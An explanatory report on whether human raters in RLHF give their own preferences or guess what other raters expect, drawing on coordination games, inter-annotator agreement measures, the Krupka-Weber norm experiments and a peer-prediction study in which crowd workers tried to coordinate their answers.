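# When human feedback becomes a guess about what other raters will say

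## What raters are asked, and the other question they may answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. AI companies hire people to compare or score a model's outputs, and use the results to train and test the model. In this report, a rater is anyone who judges an item for pay or on request, including crowd workers, annotators, labelers and "AI trainers". In its 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs that workers from data platforms do for the company. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses human trainers much as Google uses human raters to check its search results.

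For an example of the work, take two poems. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, prints the replies of two chatbots to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One reply runs in neat rhymed couplets. The other rhymes loosely and plays on the old idea that a goldfish remembers only three seconds, so that every lap of the bowl feels new. A rater sees the two side by side and clicks on one. That click could be an answer to any of these questions:

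- Which poem is better?
- Which poem would most raters pick?
- Which poem does the reviewer who checks this work expect?

Often all three questions have the same answer, so it hardly matters which one the rater had in mind. But suppose the rater prefers the looser poem for its joke about memory, guesses that most people like tidy rhymes, and remembers a reviewer overruling an earlier choice of free verse. The couplets are then the expected answer, meaning the one the rater believes other raters, a reviewer or the client will give or want. Whichever question the rater answers, the stored record has the same form: a prompt, two replies and a mark showing which reply was chosen.

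Outsiders can seldom find out even what the client officially asked raters. Lambert notes that buyers and vendors of preference data agree on detailed instructions, which labs normally keep private. OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, are an exception. Lambert also lists whether raters follow the instructions or their own values as an open question. The companion textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adds that nobody outside the companies knows exactly how a published statement of intended model behavior translates into data collection.

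### From a rater's choice to a reward

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, describe the standard procedure in three stages:

1. Raters compare pairs of responses and indicate which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It assigns each response a single number, its reward.
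3. Developers fine-tune the chatbot so that its responses earn as high a reward as possible.

The second stage needs a rule for turning comparisons into numbers. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt *x* and two responses *A* and *B*, with rewards *r*(*x*, *A*) and *r*(*x*, *B*), the probability that a rater prefers *A* is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

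where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 in favor of *A* gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing. Training runs the formula backwards: developers adjust the reward model until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. If 80 raters in 100 choose the couplets, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39.

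The formula has no term for the rater's reason. If those 80 raters were guessing what other raters would choose, the developers trained a reward model to predict those guesses.

The procedure therefore assumes, as Ghafouri and colleagues spell out, that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining answers recovers the true signal where raters disagree. They accept that this is a reasonable approximation for many tasks, particularly where one response is plainly better. But when raters give the answer they think is expected instead of their own view, the task no longer captures their preference.

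Raters may sometimes have no settled opinion to report. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues collected 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), which applies psychologists' work on "choice blindness" to RLHF, reports that raters do not notice when experimenters swap their recorded preferences. A rater without a settled opinion has little reason not to guess what others would say, but inconsistent ratings do not show that raters do this.

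Raters also set aside their own judgment for reasons other than matching other raters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites work by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgments to instill norms they thought desirable. A gap between what raters think and what they click therefore does not by itself show that they are predicting each other.

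### Coordination games and focal points

Game theorists call it a coordination game when people try to predict each other because each gains by choosing what the others choose. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does the same, so the payoffs alone don't determine which side people choose.

The economist Thomas Schelling asked how people coordinate when they cannot talk. In the best-known puzzle from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), you have to meet someone in New York City, but the two of you have not agreed on a place and cannot communicate. More than half of Schelling's respondents, who were in New Haven, Connecticut, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Nearly all of them chose noon when asked to name the hour as well. Schelling called an option like this a focal point, meaning that it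 stands out and each person can count on the other to see that it does. It needs no other merit because, as Schelling wrote of these puzzles, "any solution is 'correct' if enough people think so."

The answer people settle on depends heavily on who they are. In *Thomas Schelling* (Steelman, 2005), an interview for a Federal Reserve magazine, Schelling explained that many of the original respondents were Yale students at a time when most New England colleges were single-sex. Couples met in New York, and the trains all went to Grand Central. Later students almost never chose Grand Central. Similarly, the choices of raters who are trying to match each other should depend on whom they imagine the other raters to be.

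Two of Schelling's other puzzles are closer to rating. In one, five candidates compete in a first ballot, where Robinson gets 29 votes, Jones gets 28 and the rest are well behind. In the second ballot, every voter cares only about voting with the majority, and knows that the others do too. Of 22 respondents, 20 voted for Robinson, but we can't learn from those votes whether Robinson would be any good. In the other puzzle, two players win money only if they both say "heads" or both say "tails". Heads pays player A $3 and player B $2, and tails reverses the amounts. Of 22 people in B's position, 15 said heads. They gave up the outcome they preferred because they expected A to say heads, much as a rater might give up the looser poem. The samples were small, and Schelling called them unscientific.

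Keynes described the same kind of reasoning among professional investors in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*. He compared them to entrants in a newspaper competition who must pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the entrant whose picks come closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. It is a poor strategy to pick the faces one finds prettiest, or even those that average opinion really finds prettiest, because the other entrants aren't reporting their own tastes either. Keynes's "third degree" is to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and he believed that some people go on to the fourth and fifth. A rater can easily end up reasoning at these levels by guessing what a reviewer will think the client wants. Keynes also saw why a career might depend on such guesses, since an investor who loses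 money along with everyone else tends to keep a better reputation than one who makes money by going against the crowd.

Suppose a rater earns a bonus *b* for matching a randomly chosen colleague and expects a share *p* of colleagues to choose the couplets. Choosing the couplets then earns *bp* on average, and choosing the looser poem earns *b*(1 − *p*), a difference of *b*(2*p* − 1). With a bonus of 10 cents and an expected share of 80%, the difference is 6 cents, so a rater who prefers the looser poem will choose the couplets unless reporting honestly is worth more than 6 cents to them. If the rater expects an even split, the bonus gives them no reason to switch. Payment rules that score raters against their peers can create this incentive, and so can a reviewer who rejects unusual answers.

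### Four causes of agreement

Suppose that 90 out of 100 raters choose the same response. It may really be better in a way they can all see, for example because the other response contains an arithmetic mistake. Or the raters may gain by matching, and have all made the same guess about each other. They may have seen earlier answers, perhaps as a running total on the screen, and moved towards them, which is called herding. Or they may share a cue or a habit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists two common errors of this sort in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. Raters can make these errors while working alone and answering honestly, without considering what others would say.

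The finished labels look alike in all four cases. Changing the task, or bringing in outside evidence, can separate them.

| Change or check | Same correct perception | Reward for matching | Sight of others' answers | Shared cue or habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop rewarding matches | Agreement holds | Agreement tends to fall | Agreement holds | Agreement holds |
| Hide earlier answers | Agreement holds | Agreement holds if there is a focal point | Agreement tends to fall | Agreement holds |
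| Move the cue, e.g. pad the worse response to make it longer | Choices stay with the better response | Choices follow the cue if raters expect others to follow it | Choices follow whatever earlier raters chose | Choices follow the cue |
| Compare with an independent test of correctness | Choices pass | Choices pass only if the focal answer is right | Choices pass only if the early answers were right | Choices fail wherever the cue misleads |

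Real tasks mix these causes, so the tests are less clean than the table suggests. Raters can like longer responses and also expect other raters to choose them. Padding a response would then shift choices in both cases, and only removing the reward for matching would distinguish the two causes. Even that could mislead, since raters who have spent months under a strict reviewer may keep guessing after the reviewer has gone. A more direct approach is to ask each rater both "which do you prefer?" and "which will most raters choose?", then check which answer matches the labels that rater gives under ordinary working conditions.

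The independent test is often missing too. Lambert remarks that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. Nobody can check which goldfish poem is better the way they can check a sum, so it is hard to establish that raters who agree about a poem share the "same correct perception", and their agreement tends to take the place of the missing test.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which raters give the same labels to the same items. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of the ways to measure it, starts from the plain percentage of matching labels and points out its weakness: two raters who both use one label most of the time will often match by coincidence. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two raters, corrects for this:

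$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

In a hypothetical example, two raters each compare the same 100 pairs of responses and click the left or right one.

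| | Rater 2: left | Rater 2: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: left** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Rater 1: right** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 40 = 85 pairs, so $P_o$ = 0.85. By chance, both would click left in 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275 of the pairs and both right in 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225, so $P_e$ = 0.50. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which is "substantial" on a widely used but widely disputed scale.

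Two other raters might not read the responses at all, and each click on the longer one because they expect the other to do so. They agree on all 100 pairs. If the longer response is on the left in half of them, $P_e$ is still 0.50 and kappa is 1, higher than for the two raters who read the responses. Kappa corrects only for the agreement expected if two people click independently of each other and of the items. It doesn't correct for agreement that comes from a shared rule, whether the raters follow the rule to match each other or because they actually prefer long answers.

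Kappa can also mislead in the opposite direction. *PairPref* (2026) tests when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user. Two people judged, among other things, whether a user's stated preference still held in each of 400 situations. They agreed every time, but kappa was undefined because both raters gave every item the same label, which makes $P_e$ equal to 1 and the formula divide by zero. As *PairPref* explains, agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions.

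James distinguishes reliability (whether raters apply a scheme consistently) from validity (whether they are measuring the intended thing). Agreement is evidence only of reliability. Tight deadlines push raters towards superficial judgments, which may increase agreement. A homogeneous group of experts can also agree closely while sharing a bias.

An experiment with hate-speech labels shows how much agreement can change when raters get different instructions for the same items. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. They asked one group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Its members agreed 74% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.20 (in Fleiss's version, which handles more than two raters). Another group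 used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Its members agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78.

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the difference is due to the instructions. Raters who were told to leave out their personal views agreed far more. That instruction was appropriate, because a company that enforces a content policy needs labels that follow the policy. These raters weren't guessing either, since they had the client's answer in writing. But it would be a serious mistake to take the 0.78 as a sign that 20 people had independently felt the same way about the posts.

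The remaining group got the question about criteria with only a short definition of hate speech. Its kappa was 0.15, and the posts its members disagreed about did not differ systematically from those the "personally feel" group disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little guidance fall back on their own views. An official-sounding question was not enough to make these raters agree. They would have needed something like a detailed rule, a visible answer or an obvious guess about what everyone else would say.

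## Experiments that pay people to give the most common answer

Researchers can easily have people in a laboratory guess what everyone else will say, then compare those guesses with the answers people give freely. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) did this in *The Nature of Salience* with requests such as "name any flower". Some participants could answer however they liked. Others were asked to try to give the same answer as a randomly chosen, anonymous partner in the room. Geurts's lecture slides, *Common salience* (2015), list the most frequent answers.

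| Request | Answering freely | Trying to match a partner | Chance that two people match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose (35%), daffodil (14%), daisy (10%), tulip (9%) | Rose (67%), daisy (13%), daffodil (7%) | 16% free, 47% matching |
| Any year | 1971 (8%), 1990 (7%), 2000 (7%), 1968 (6%) | 1990 (61%), 2000 (11%), 1969 (6%) | 2% free, 39% matching |
| Any color | Blue (39%), red (33%), green (12.5%) | Red (59%), blue (28%) | 27% free, 42% matching |
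| Any positive number | 7 (11%), 2 (10%), 10 (6%), 1 (4.5%) | 1 (40%), 7 (14%), 10 (13%), 2 (11%) | 3% free, 21% matching |

The last column estimates the chance that two people drawn at random under the same instruction give the same answer. It is the sum of the squares of the listed shares, and it is somewhat too low because it leaves out rarer answers.

Trying to match other people's answers mostly increased the lead that roses already had among flowers. The most common color was blue when people answered freely and red when they tried to match. The number 1 rose from under 5% of answers to 40%. Anyone who mistook the matching answers for free ones would overestimate the lead for roses and misidentify the most common color and number.

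These requests are very different from rating work, though, because nobody had to judge anything. Few people mind whether they write down 1 or 7, so participants lost nothing by switching.

### Predicting other people's picks and coordinating with them

Someone trying to match other people's answers may expect them to answer honestly or to be guessing too. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested how people coordinate by giving them different tasks with the same kind of list. In one task, people picked any item they liked. In another, they guessed someone else's pick. In the coordination task, two people had to choose the same item, and both knew it.

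The answers to the guessing and coordination tasks could differ a lot. In Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (2024), participants in the Netherlands saw a list of Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17% guessed that another person had picked Mannheim, but 44% chose it when they had to coordinate. Mannheim is the odd one out, a lesser-known city among famous capitals, and people could count on each other to notice that. In England, the list was Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, and participants ignored Calais, the odd one out. Instead, 51% guessed that others had picked Paris, and 61% chose it when coordinating.

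Bardsley and colleagues compared two theories. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, people imagine what an unreflective person would pick and choose that, or choose the best reply to someone who reasons this way. According to team reasoning theory, people look for a rule that would serve everyone if everyone followed it, such as "choose the one that is different". One of their experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

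Some philosophers doubt that either kind of reasoning can be fully rational. Geurts relays Gilbert's 1989 argument that I have no reason to choose an option just because it stands out, since I also need a reason to think you will choose it, and you need a reason to think I will. Geurts replies that people have limited powers of reasoning, and that it is rational to take each other's limits into account.

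For raters, the Mannheim result means that when everyone is trying to match, many can choose the same answer even if few of them think anyone else would pick it freely. When raters compare two chatbot responses, neither can be the odd one out, but one response in a list of four might be. The middle or end of a rating scale might also stand out and attract raters for reasons unrelated to the item.

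People trying to match each other's answers do not always succeed. Gneezy and Rottenstreich gave students in San Diego sets of two American presidents and one Chinese city, and offered $5 to those who chose the same item as their partner. The students shuffled cards with the names on them, so they could not match by choosing the first item in a list. In the last task, they instead earned the money by finding the item that differed from the others. The table gives the share who chose the Chinese city in each task.

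| Set | Picked freely | Guessed that a partner had picked it | Chose it to coordinate | Chose it as the different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 48% | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 40% | 51% | 38% | 92% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 27% | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 71% | 76% | 74% | 94% |

When the options were Tianjin and two obscure presidents, Buchanan and Pierce, most students chose Tianjin, and two students drawn at random would match 47% of the time. When the options were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, students could easily tell which item was different when asked, but they did not use the difference to coordinate. Their choices were spread almost evenly, so two students drawn at random would match about 33% of the time, no better than if they had chosen blindly.

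Low agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that they are giving their own judgments. They may be trying to match each other and failing because several answers seem equally obvious.

### The Krupka-Weber method

In these games no answer was better than another. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, a 2013 paper by Krupka and Weber, applied the same idea to judgments about right and wrong. Krupka and Weber wanted to measure social norms, which they define as collective perceptions of how appropriate different actions are. On this definition a norm consists partly of what people believe others recognize as right, so they wanted the answer participants expected from others and designed the payment to discourage personal opinions.

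Their method has become a standard tool in economics, and works like this:

1. The researchers describe a situation and list everything that the person in it could do.
2. They ask participants to rate each action as "very socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially appropriate" or "very socially appropriate". They leave out a neutral rating because people trying to match might choose the middle of the scale just for being the middle.
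3. They explain that they will draw one action at random at the end. Anyone whose rating of that action is the same as the most common rating in the session earns a bonus. In the original experiment it was $5 or $10, depending on the site, on top of $7 for turning up.
4. After the session they convert the four ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and take the average for each action.

Because participants do not know which action will count, they have a reason to try to match on all of them.

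Krupka and Weber used the method on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. In the standard version, the decider starts with $10 and can give away any whole number of dollars. In a "bully" version, both people start with $5, and the decider can give money to the other person or take it from them. The same final divisions are possible in both versions. The researchers recruited 199 people who did not play the game to rate the actions.

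In the standard version, 82% rated giving nothing as very inappropriate and 83% rated an equal split as very appropriate. Participants most often rated leaving the other person with $2 as "somewhat inappropriate" when it meant giving $2 and "very inappropriate" when it meant taking $3, although the final split was the same. They agreed less about very generous gifts. Giving away all $10 was rated very appropriate by 43% and very inappropriate by 26%. Krupka and Weber suggest that some people may think it possible to be too generous, as with an overly expensive present.

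They then used the ratings to predict what other people would do with real money. They assumed that a person gets the following value from an action *a*:

$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma N(a)$$

Here π(*a*) is the money the person ends up with and *V* is how much they value it. *N*(*a*) is the average rating of the action, between −1 and 1, and γ is how much the person cares about doing what is socially appropriate. Someone with a γ of zero takes the most money. For everyone else, a change in the ratings can change the choice even if the amounts stay the same. In the bully version, for example, every division that favored the decider had a lower rating than in the standard version, so more people should choose the equal split.

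Krupka and Weber report that differences in the ratings explain almost all of the otherwise surprising differences in behavior between versions of the game. They estimate that people would give up about $5 to do something socially appropriate rather than inappropriate.

This is good evidence that matching answers can contain real information. If participants had coordinated on some irrelevant feature of the scale, we would not expect their ratings to predict how strangers behave with money. But participants were not asked what they personally thought of each action, so we don't know how far their own judgments differed from the answers they expected others to give.

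Krupka and Weber explain that the method measures a norm only if participants share a view of the action and use it to match each other's ratings. The theory does not guarantee this, because people could match on any rating.

### Adding smiley faces to the scale

Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tested whether participants use the norm even when an easier cue is available. They put a face above each of the four ratings, from a red frown to a dark green smile, like the faces on airport feedback machines.

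The researchers first tested the faces without any ratings. They offered 252 crowd workers $2 each for choosing the face that most others chose. When the faces were all the same size, 78% chose the dark green smiling face. Some explained that they associated a happy face with winning money. When the researchers enlarged the green face from 80 to 95 pixels, 88% chose it, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. In a separate group that saw the enlarged version, 84% said the green face stood out most.

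In the main experiment, 773 crowd workers rated actions in the standard dictator game. They earned a $2 bonus if their rating of a randomly drawn action matched the most common one. They saw the ordinary scale, the scale with four equal faces, or the scale with the green face enlarged. The table shows how many chose "very socially appropriate", the rating under the green face.

| Amount given away | No faces | Equal faces | Green face enlarged |
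|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| $3 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| $5 | 86% | 81% | 80% |
| $6 | 56% | 58% | 57% |
| $7 | 40% | 54% | 49% |
| $8 | 38% | 54% | 53% |
| $9 | 37% | 52% | 49% |
| $10 | 37% | 53% | 52% |

For gifts of up to half the money, the faces made no detectable difference. For gifts of $8 or more, the share of top ratings rose by at least 12 percentage points with either set of faces, and these increases were statistically significant. For gifts of $7, the increase was significant only with equal faces.

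The pattern makes sense if people want to match others' answers. Someone who expects more than 80% of others to call an equal split very appropriate has nothing to gain by following a smile. For a gift of $10, 37% chose the top of the ordinary scale and 34% chose the bottom, so even a weak hint about which answer others will choose is useful.

The gains came from different ratings for different gifts. At $8 they came almost entirely from "somewhat appropriate", which fell from 27% to 13% or 14%, while the two inappropriate ratings barely changed. At $10, with the green face enlarged, the "very inappropriate" share fell from 34% to 23%. So the faces mainly made approval look stronger for some gifts, but also made disapproval look rarer for others.

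But we can't be sure that the faces worked by helping people coordinate. Every participant earned money for matching, so there is no comparison group that gave its own opinions. A green smile might also make people feel warmer towards a generous gift, or make the top rating seem to mean "nice" instead of "correct". Enlarging the green face didn't increase the effect, although it had made the face stand out far more in the earlier test.

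The two experiments also produced almost the same level of agreement, but for different reasons. In one, 88% chose the enlarged green face, which meant nothing. In the other, 86% of those who saw no faces gave the equal split the top rating, which reflects a norm that earlier experiments had also found.

### Asking people to match, with and without pay

Fallucchi and Nosenzo kept the payment the same and varied the cue, whereas Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026) varied the payment in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*. They ran three studies in Britain and told all 5,114 participants to give the rating that most other participants would give.

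In the first study, 1,105 people read three short stories. About half could earn £1 for each rating that matched the most common one, a generous bonus for a task that took about five minutes and paid a basic fee of 60 pence. The rest also aimed to match the most common rating but could not earn a bonus.

In one story, a doctor ignores a beggar after reading an article which suggests that it is "very socially appropriate" to ignore people asking for money on the street. The quoted phrase is a planted cue that repeats the exact wording of the top rating. If payment makes people use any cue that might help them match other raters, the paid group should have rated the doctor more favorably. The average ratings were nearly the same, at 0.288 in the paid group and 0.279 in the unpaid group on a scale from −1 to 1.

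Another story described a drug company that raised its price when demand increased. The researchers wondered whether the thought of earning money would make profit-seeking look more acceptable, but the paid group judged the company a little more harshly.

This is consistent with the smiley experiment, where everyone earned money for matches but people saw different scales, and the scale affected some of their ratings. In the doctor story, everyone saw the cue and was trying to match, so the comparison can only show whether money made the cue more powerful. Measuring how powerful the cue was to begin with would require a group that read the story without it. A sentence inside a story may also be a weaker cue than a face on the scale itself.

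Fallucchi and colleagues go further, concluding that there is no empirical support for this kind of distortion. They cite the 2022 version of the smiley study, which also used geometric shapes, as finding no evidence for it. That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 figures for gifts of $8 or more. The earlier paper's summary is more qualified and says that the method is robust where there is a clear norm and more vulnerable where there isn't.

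Payment did make a difference in the second study. Its 2,512 participants copied strings of letters and numbers, then saw a truthful comparison with someone who had done better or worse. The researchers asked them to rate the idea of giving a 50 pence bonus to the better performer. Again, they were supposed to give the most common rating, not their own view.

When people weren't paid for matching, those who would lose under this rule rated it at 0.626 on average, and those who would gain rated it at 0.705. The losers' answers leaned towards their own interests, even though the researchers had asked them about other people's ratings. When a match earned £1, the averages were 0.674 and 0.667, so the gap almost disappeared.

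This result warrants some caution. The unpaid gap comes from two rounds of data collection, and the smaller first round showed almost no gap (0.671 against 0.680). The researchers ran the paid version later as a separate experiment, rather than randomly assigning people to paid and unpaid versions at the same time. The reduction in the gap was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin.

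The third study is relevant to raters who try to please a client. The researchers asked 1,497 men to rate stories about matters such as sexism at work and to match the ratings of other men. Each participant saw a photograph of either a male or a female researcher. A separate test had found that people expect women to be less accepting than men of the behavior in the stories. If participants were adjusting their answers to suit the researcher, those who saw a woman should have judged the behavior more harshly. They did not, even though nobody was paid for a match. However, a photograph is mild pressure compared with a reviewer who can reject someone's work.

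Most other tests have found that payment makes little difference. Fallucchi and colleagues review four of them:

- Veselý (2015) found no difference between paid and unpaid ratings of another bargaining game among 270 students.
- Groenendyk and colleagues (2023) asked American liberals and conservatives about norms on policy positions, and found only limited signs that payment made the answers less noisy.
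- König-Kersting (2024), with 1,228 crowd workers, found no difference in ratings of the dictator game.
- Huffman and colleagues (2024) found no difference among 751 people across several ways of measuring norms.

In these studies the unpaid participants also had instructions to report what others thought, so the results suggest that a clear instruction to match others' answers may be enough and that money adds little. The studies do not compare people trying to match with people giving their own opinions.

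Participants also don't always understand the instructions. In the first study, Fallucchi and colleagues asked participants whether their task was to give their own opinion, match the most common rating, say what was legal, or say how common the behavior was. Only 57% of the unpaid group and 60% of the paid group chose correctly, although they had just had the chance to reread the instructions. In the second study, which offered three options instead of four, the figures were 61% and 72%. The researchers then told everyone the right answer before the rating began.

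### How far this carries over to ratings of chatbot answers

None of these experiments used chatbot responses, and their participants were explicitly told to match other people. A company that collects preference data normally asks raters which response is better. Whether raters try to match others anyway will depend on how the company pays and checks them. The experiments suggest which ratings would change if raters did try.

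Ratings should change least where one response is clearly better to everyone, for example because the other gets a sum wrong. Similarly, people judging an equal split in the dictator game can use a shared standard both to form their own view and to predict the views of others.

The two goldfish poems are more like the gift of $10, because readers may reasonably disagree about them. A rater who wants to match the others therefore has to look for a hint. Length, neat formatting or a confident tone could serve as that hint, as the green smile did. As Lambert observed, developers use preferences where there is no right answer, so much preference data may come from cases like this. Applying these findings to poems or chatbots is an inference from how people rated gifts of money, and nobody in these studies tested it.

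Paying raters to match the majority could make the problem worse in close cases, because it gives them a stronger incentive to follow even a slight lean in what they expect others to choose. Suppose a rater thinks each colleague has a 60% chance of choosing the couplets. Under the earlier bonus of 10 cents for matching one colleague, choosing the couplets is worth only 2 cents more than choosing the looser poem. If the 10 cents instead depends on matching the majority of 51 colleagues who choose independently, the couplets will win about 93% of the time, so choosing them is worth about 8.5 cents more.

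Fallucchi and Nosenzo suggest repeating a survey with smileys added to the rating scale. If the ratings change a lot, there was probably no clear norm to measure. A company could run a similar test by changing the formatting of two responses but not the words. If many choices change, the raters had no firm shared view of the words. As with padded responses, the company would also have to stop rewarding agreement to find out whether the raters were matching each other or liked the layout.

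Asking raters to guess what others would say can also be useful, because their own judgments may be self-serving, like those of the people who stood to lose the 50 pence. Suppose a company asks programmers to rate a chatbot's advice on whether a business should replace its programmers. Asking them what most people would think of the advice, with a bonus for guessing correctly, might produce less biased answers. The company would need to record those answers as guesses about other people's opinions rather than as the programmers' own ratings.

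Fallucchi and colleagues recommend that researchers check whether participants understand the task, and consider excluding those who don't. Before chatbot raters start, a client could ask them whether their job is to choose the response they prefer or the one most raters would choose. This would catch raters who misunderstand the instructions, but not those who understand them and still think it safer to guess the majority's choice.

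## The candy experiment: paying crowd workers to agree

In the norm experiments, researchers wanted guesses about other people's answers. A client who hires raters usually wants each rater's own judgment, but often has nothing to check it against. If every answer pays the same, raters can click at random and finish sooner. A bonus for matching another rater discourages random clicking, but it also gives raters a reason to guess what the other will say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to pay for answers that nobody can check. It describes a computer game in which two strangers see the same picture and score if they type the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the stranger will, should type "lynx".

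Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to fix this. They still score each rater's report against other raters' reports, but they set the payments so that a rater who expects everyone else to be honest earns the most by being honest too. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published the first such rule in 2005. It relies on people's own impressions being evidence of other people's impressions. For example, an academic reviewer who likes a paper should expect other reviewers to like it more often than they like papers in general.

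Under a rule like this, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can earn more by changing only their own reports, but it is never the only one. Suppose all the other raters stop looking at the items and always give the same answer. Looking at an item then doesn't help you predict their reports, so you have no financial reason to look either. The result is an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone's reports match but nobody can learn anything about the items from them.

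### The payoffs in the candy game

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested which equilibrium people choose. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and told them a Halloween story. In the story, some children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. The house gives out M&M's and gummy bears, and M&M's make up 20% of the candies at a type A house and 70% at a type B house. Each child secretly gets one candy, and a clown then asks which kind it was. The children don't know which type of house they are at, and the clown can't check their claims.

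The candy plays the part of a rater's own judgment, and the type of house is what the client wants to find out. In treatment 1, the first of five versions of the experiment, three workers played together. The clown compared each player's claim with that of one other player, drawn at random, and paid as follows:

| Your claim | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
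| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

To work out what honest players earn, start with how often two players get the same candy.

1. Both get M&M's with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 at a type A house and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 at a type B house. The average is 0.265.
2. Both get gummy bears with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 at a type A house and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 at a type B house. The average is 0.365.
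3. The remaining 0.37 splits evenly. You have the M&M's and the other player has gummy bears with probability 0.185, and the reverse is equally likely.
4. The average payment is therefore (0.265 × $1.50) + (0.185 × $0.10) + (0.185 × $0.30) + (0.365 × $1.20), or about $0.91.

If the other players are honest, a player earns more on average by being honest too. A player with M&M's has a 59% chance of facing another player with M&M's, so telling the truth earns $0.92 on average and lying earns $0.67. For a player with gummy bears, the averages are $0.90 and $0.57.

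But if all three players always say "M&M's", each of them earns $1.50 every time. A player who says "gummy bears" instead gets only $0.30. Always saying "gummy bears" is also stable, and pays each player $1.20. Both strategies pay more than honest reporting, but the clown learns nothing about the house from either. Three honest reports of M&M's would make a type B house about 43 times as likely as a type A house, while the same reports from players who always say "M&M's" would leave the odds even.

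### Five ways of paying

The players first took a tutorial and had to pass a quiz, and 79% of those who tried the quiz eventually passed. In the first four treatments, the same group then played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' claims in earlier rounds. Everyone received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

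| Treatment | Payment | Honest payoff | Payoff if all always say the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depends on one other player; matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | Games settled on "always M&M's" rose from 8% to about 46% |
| 2 | Depends on one other player; both kinds of match pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games settled on "always gummy bears" |
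| 3 | Depends on three other players; anyone gains by breaking a unanimous vote | $0.91 | $0.80 | No game became honest |
| 4 | Depends on three other players; a unanimous vote pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game became honest |
| 5 | Flat $0.90, playing alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

In treatment 1, a third of the players said "M&M's" from beginning to end, and another third switched to it along the way. Only about 15% were honest throughout.

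Treatment 2 was meant to make coordination harder by paying $1.50 for either kind of match, so that the payments no longer made one answer the obvious choice. More players started out honest (32%, compared with 16% in treatment 1), but many of them soon noticed that gummy bears came up slightly more often, with a 55% chance. That was enough to make gummy bears the focal point, and players said in the exit survey that they had coordinated on it deliberately.

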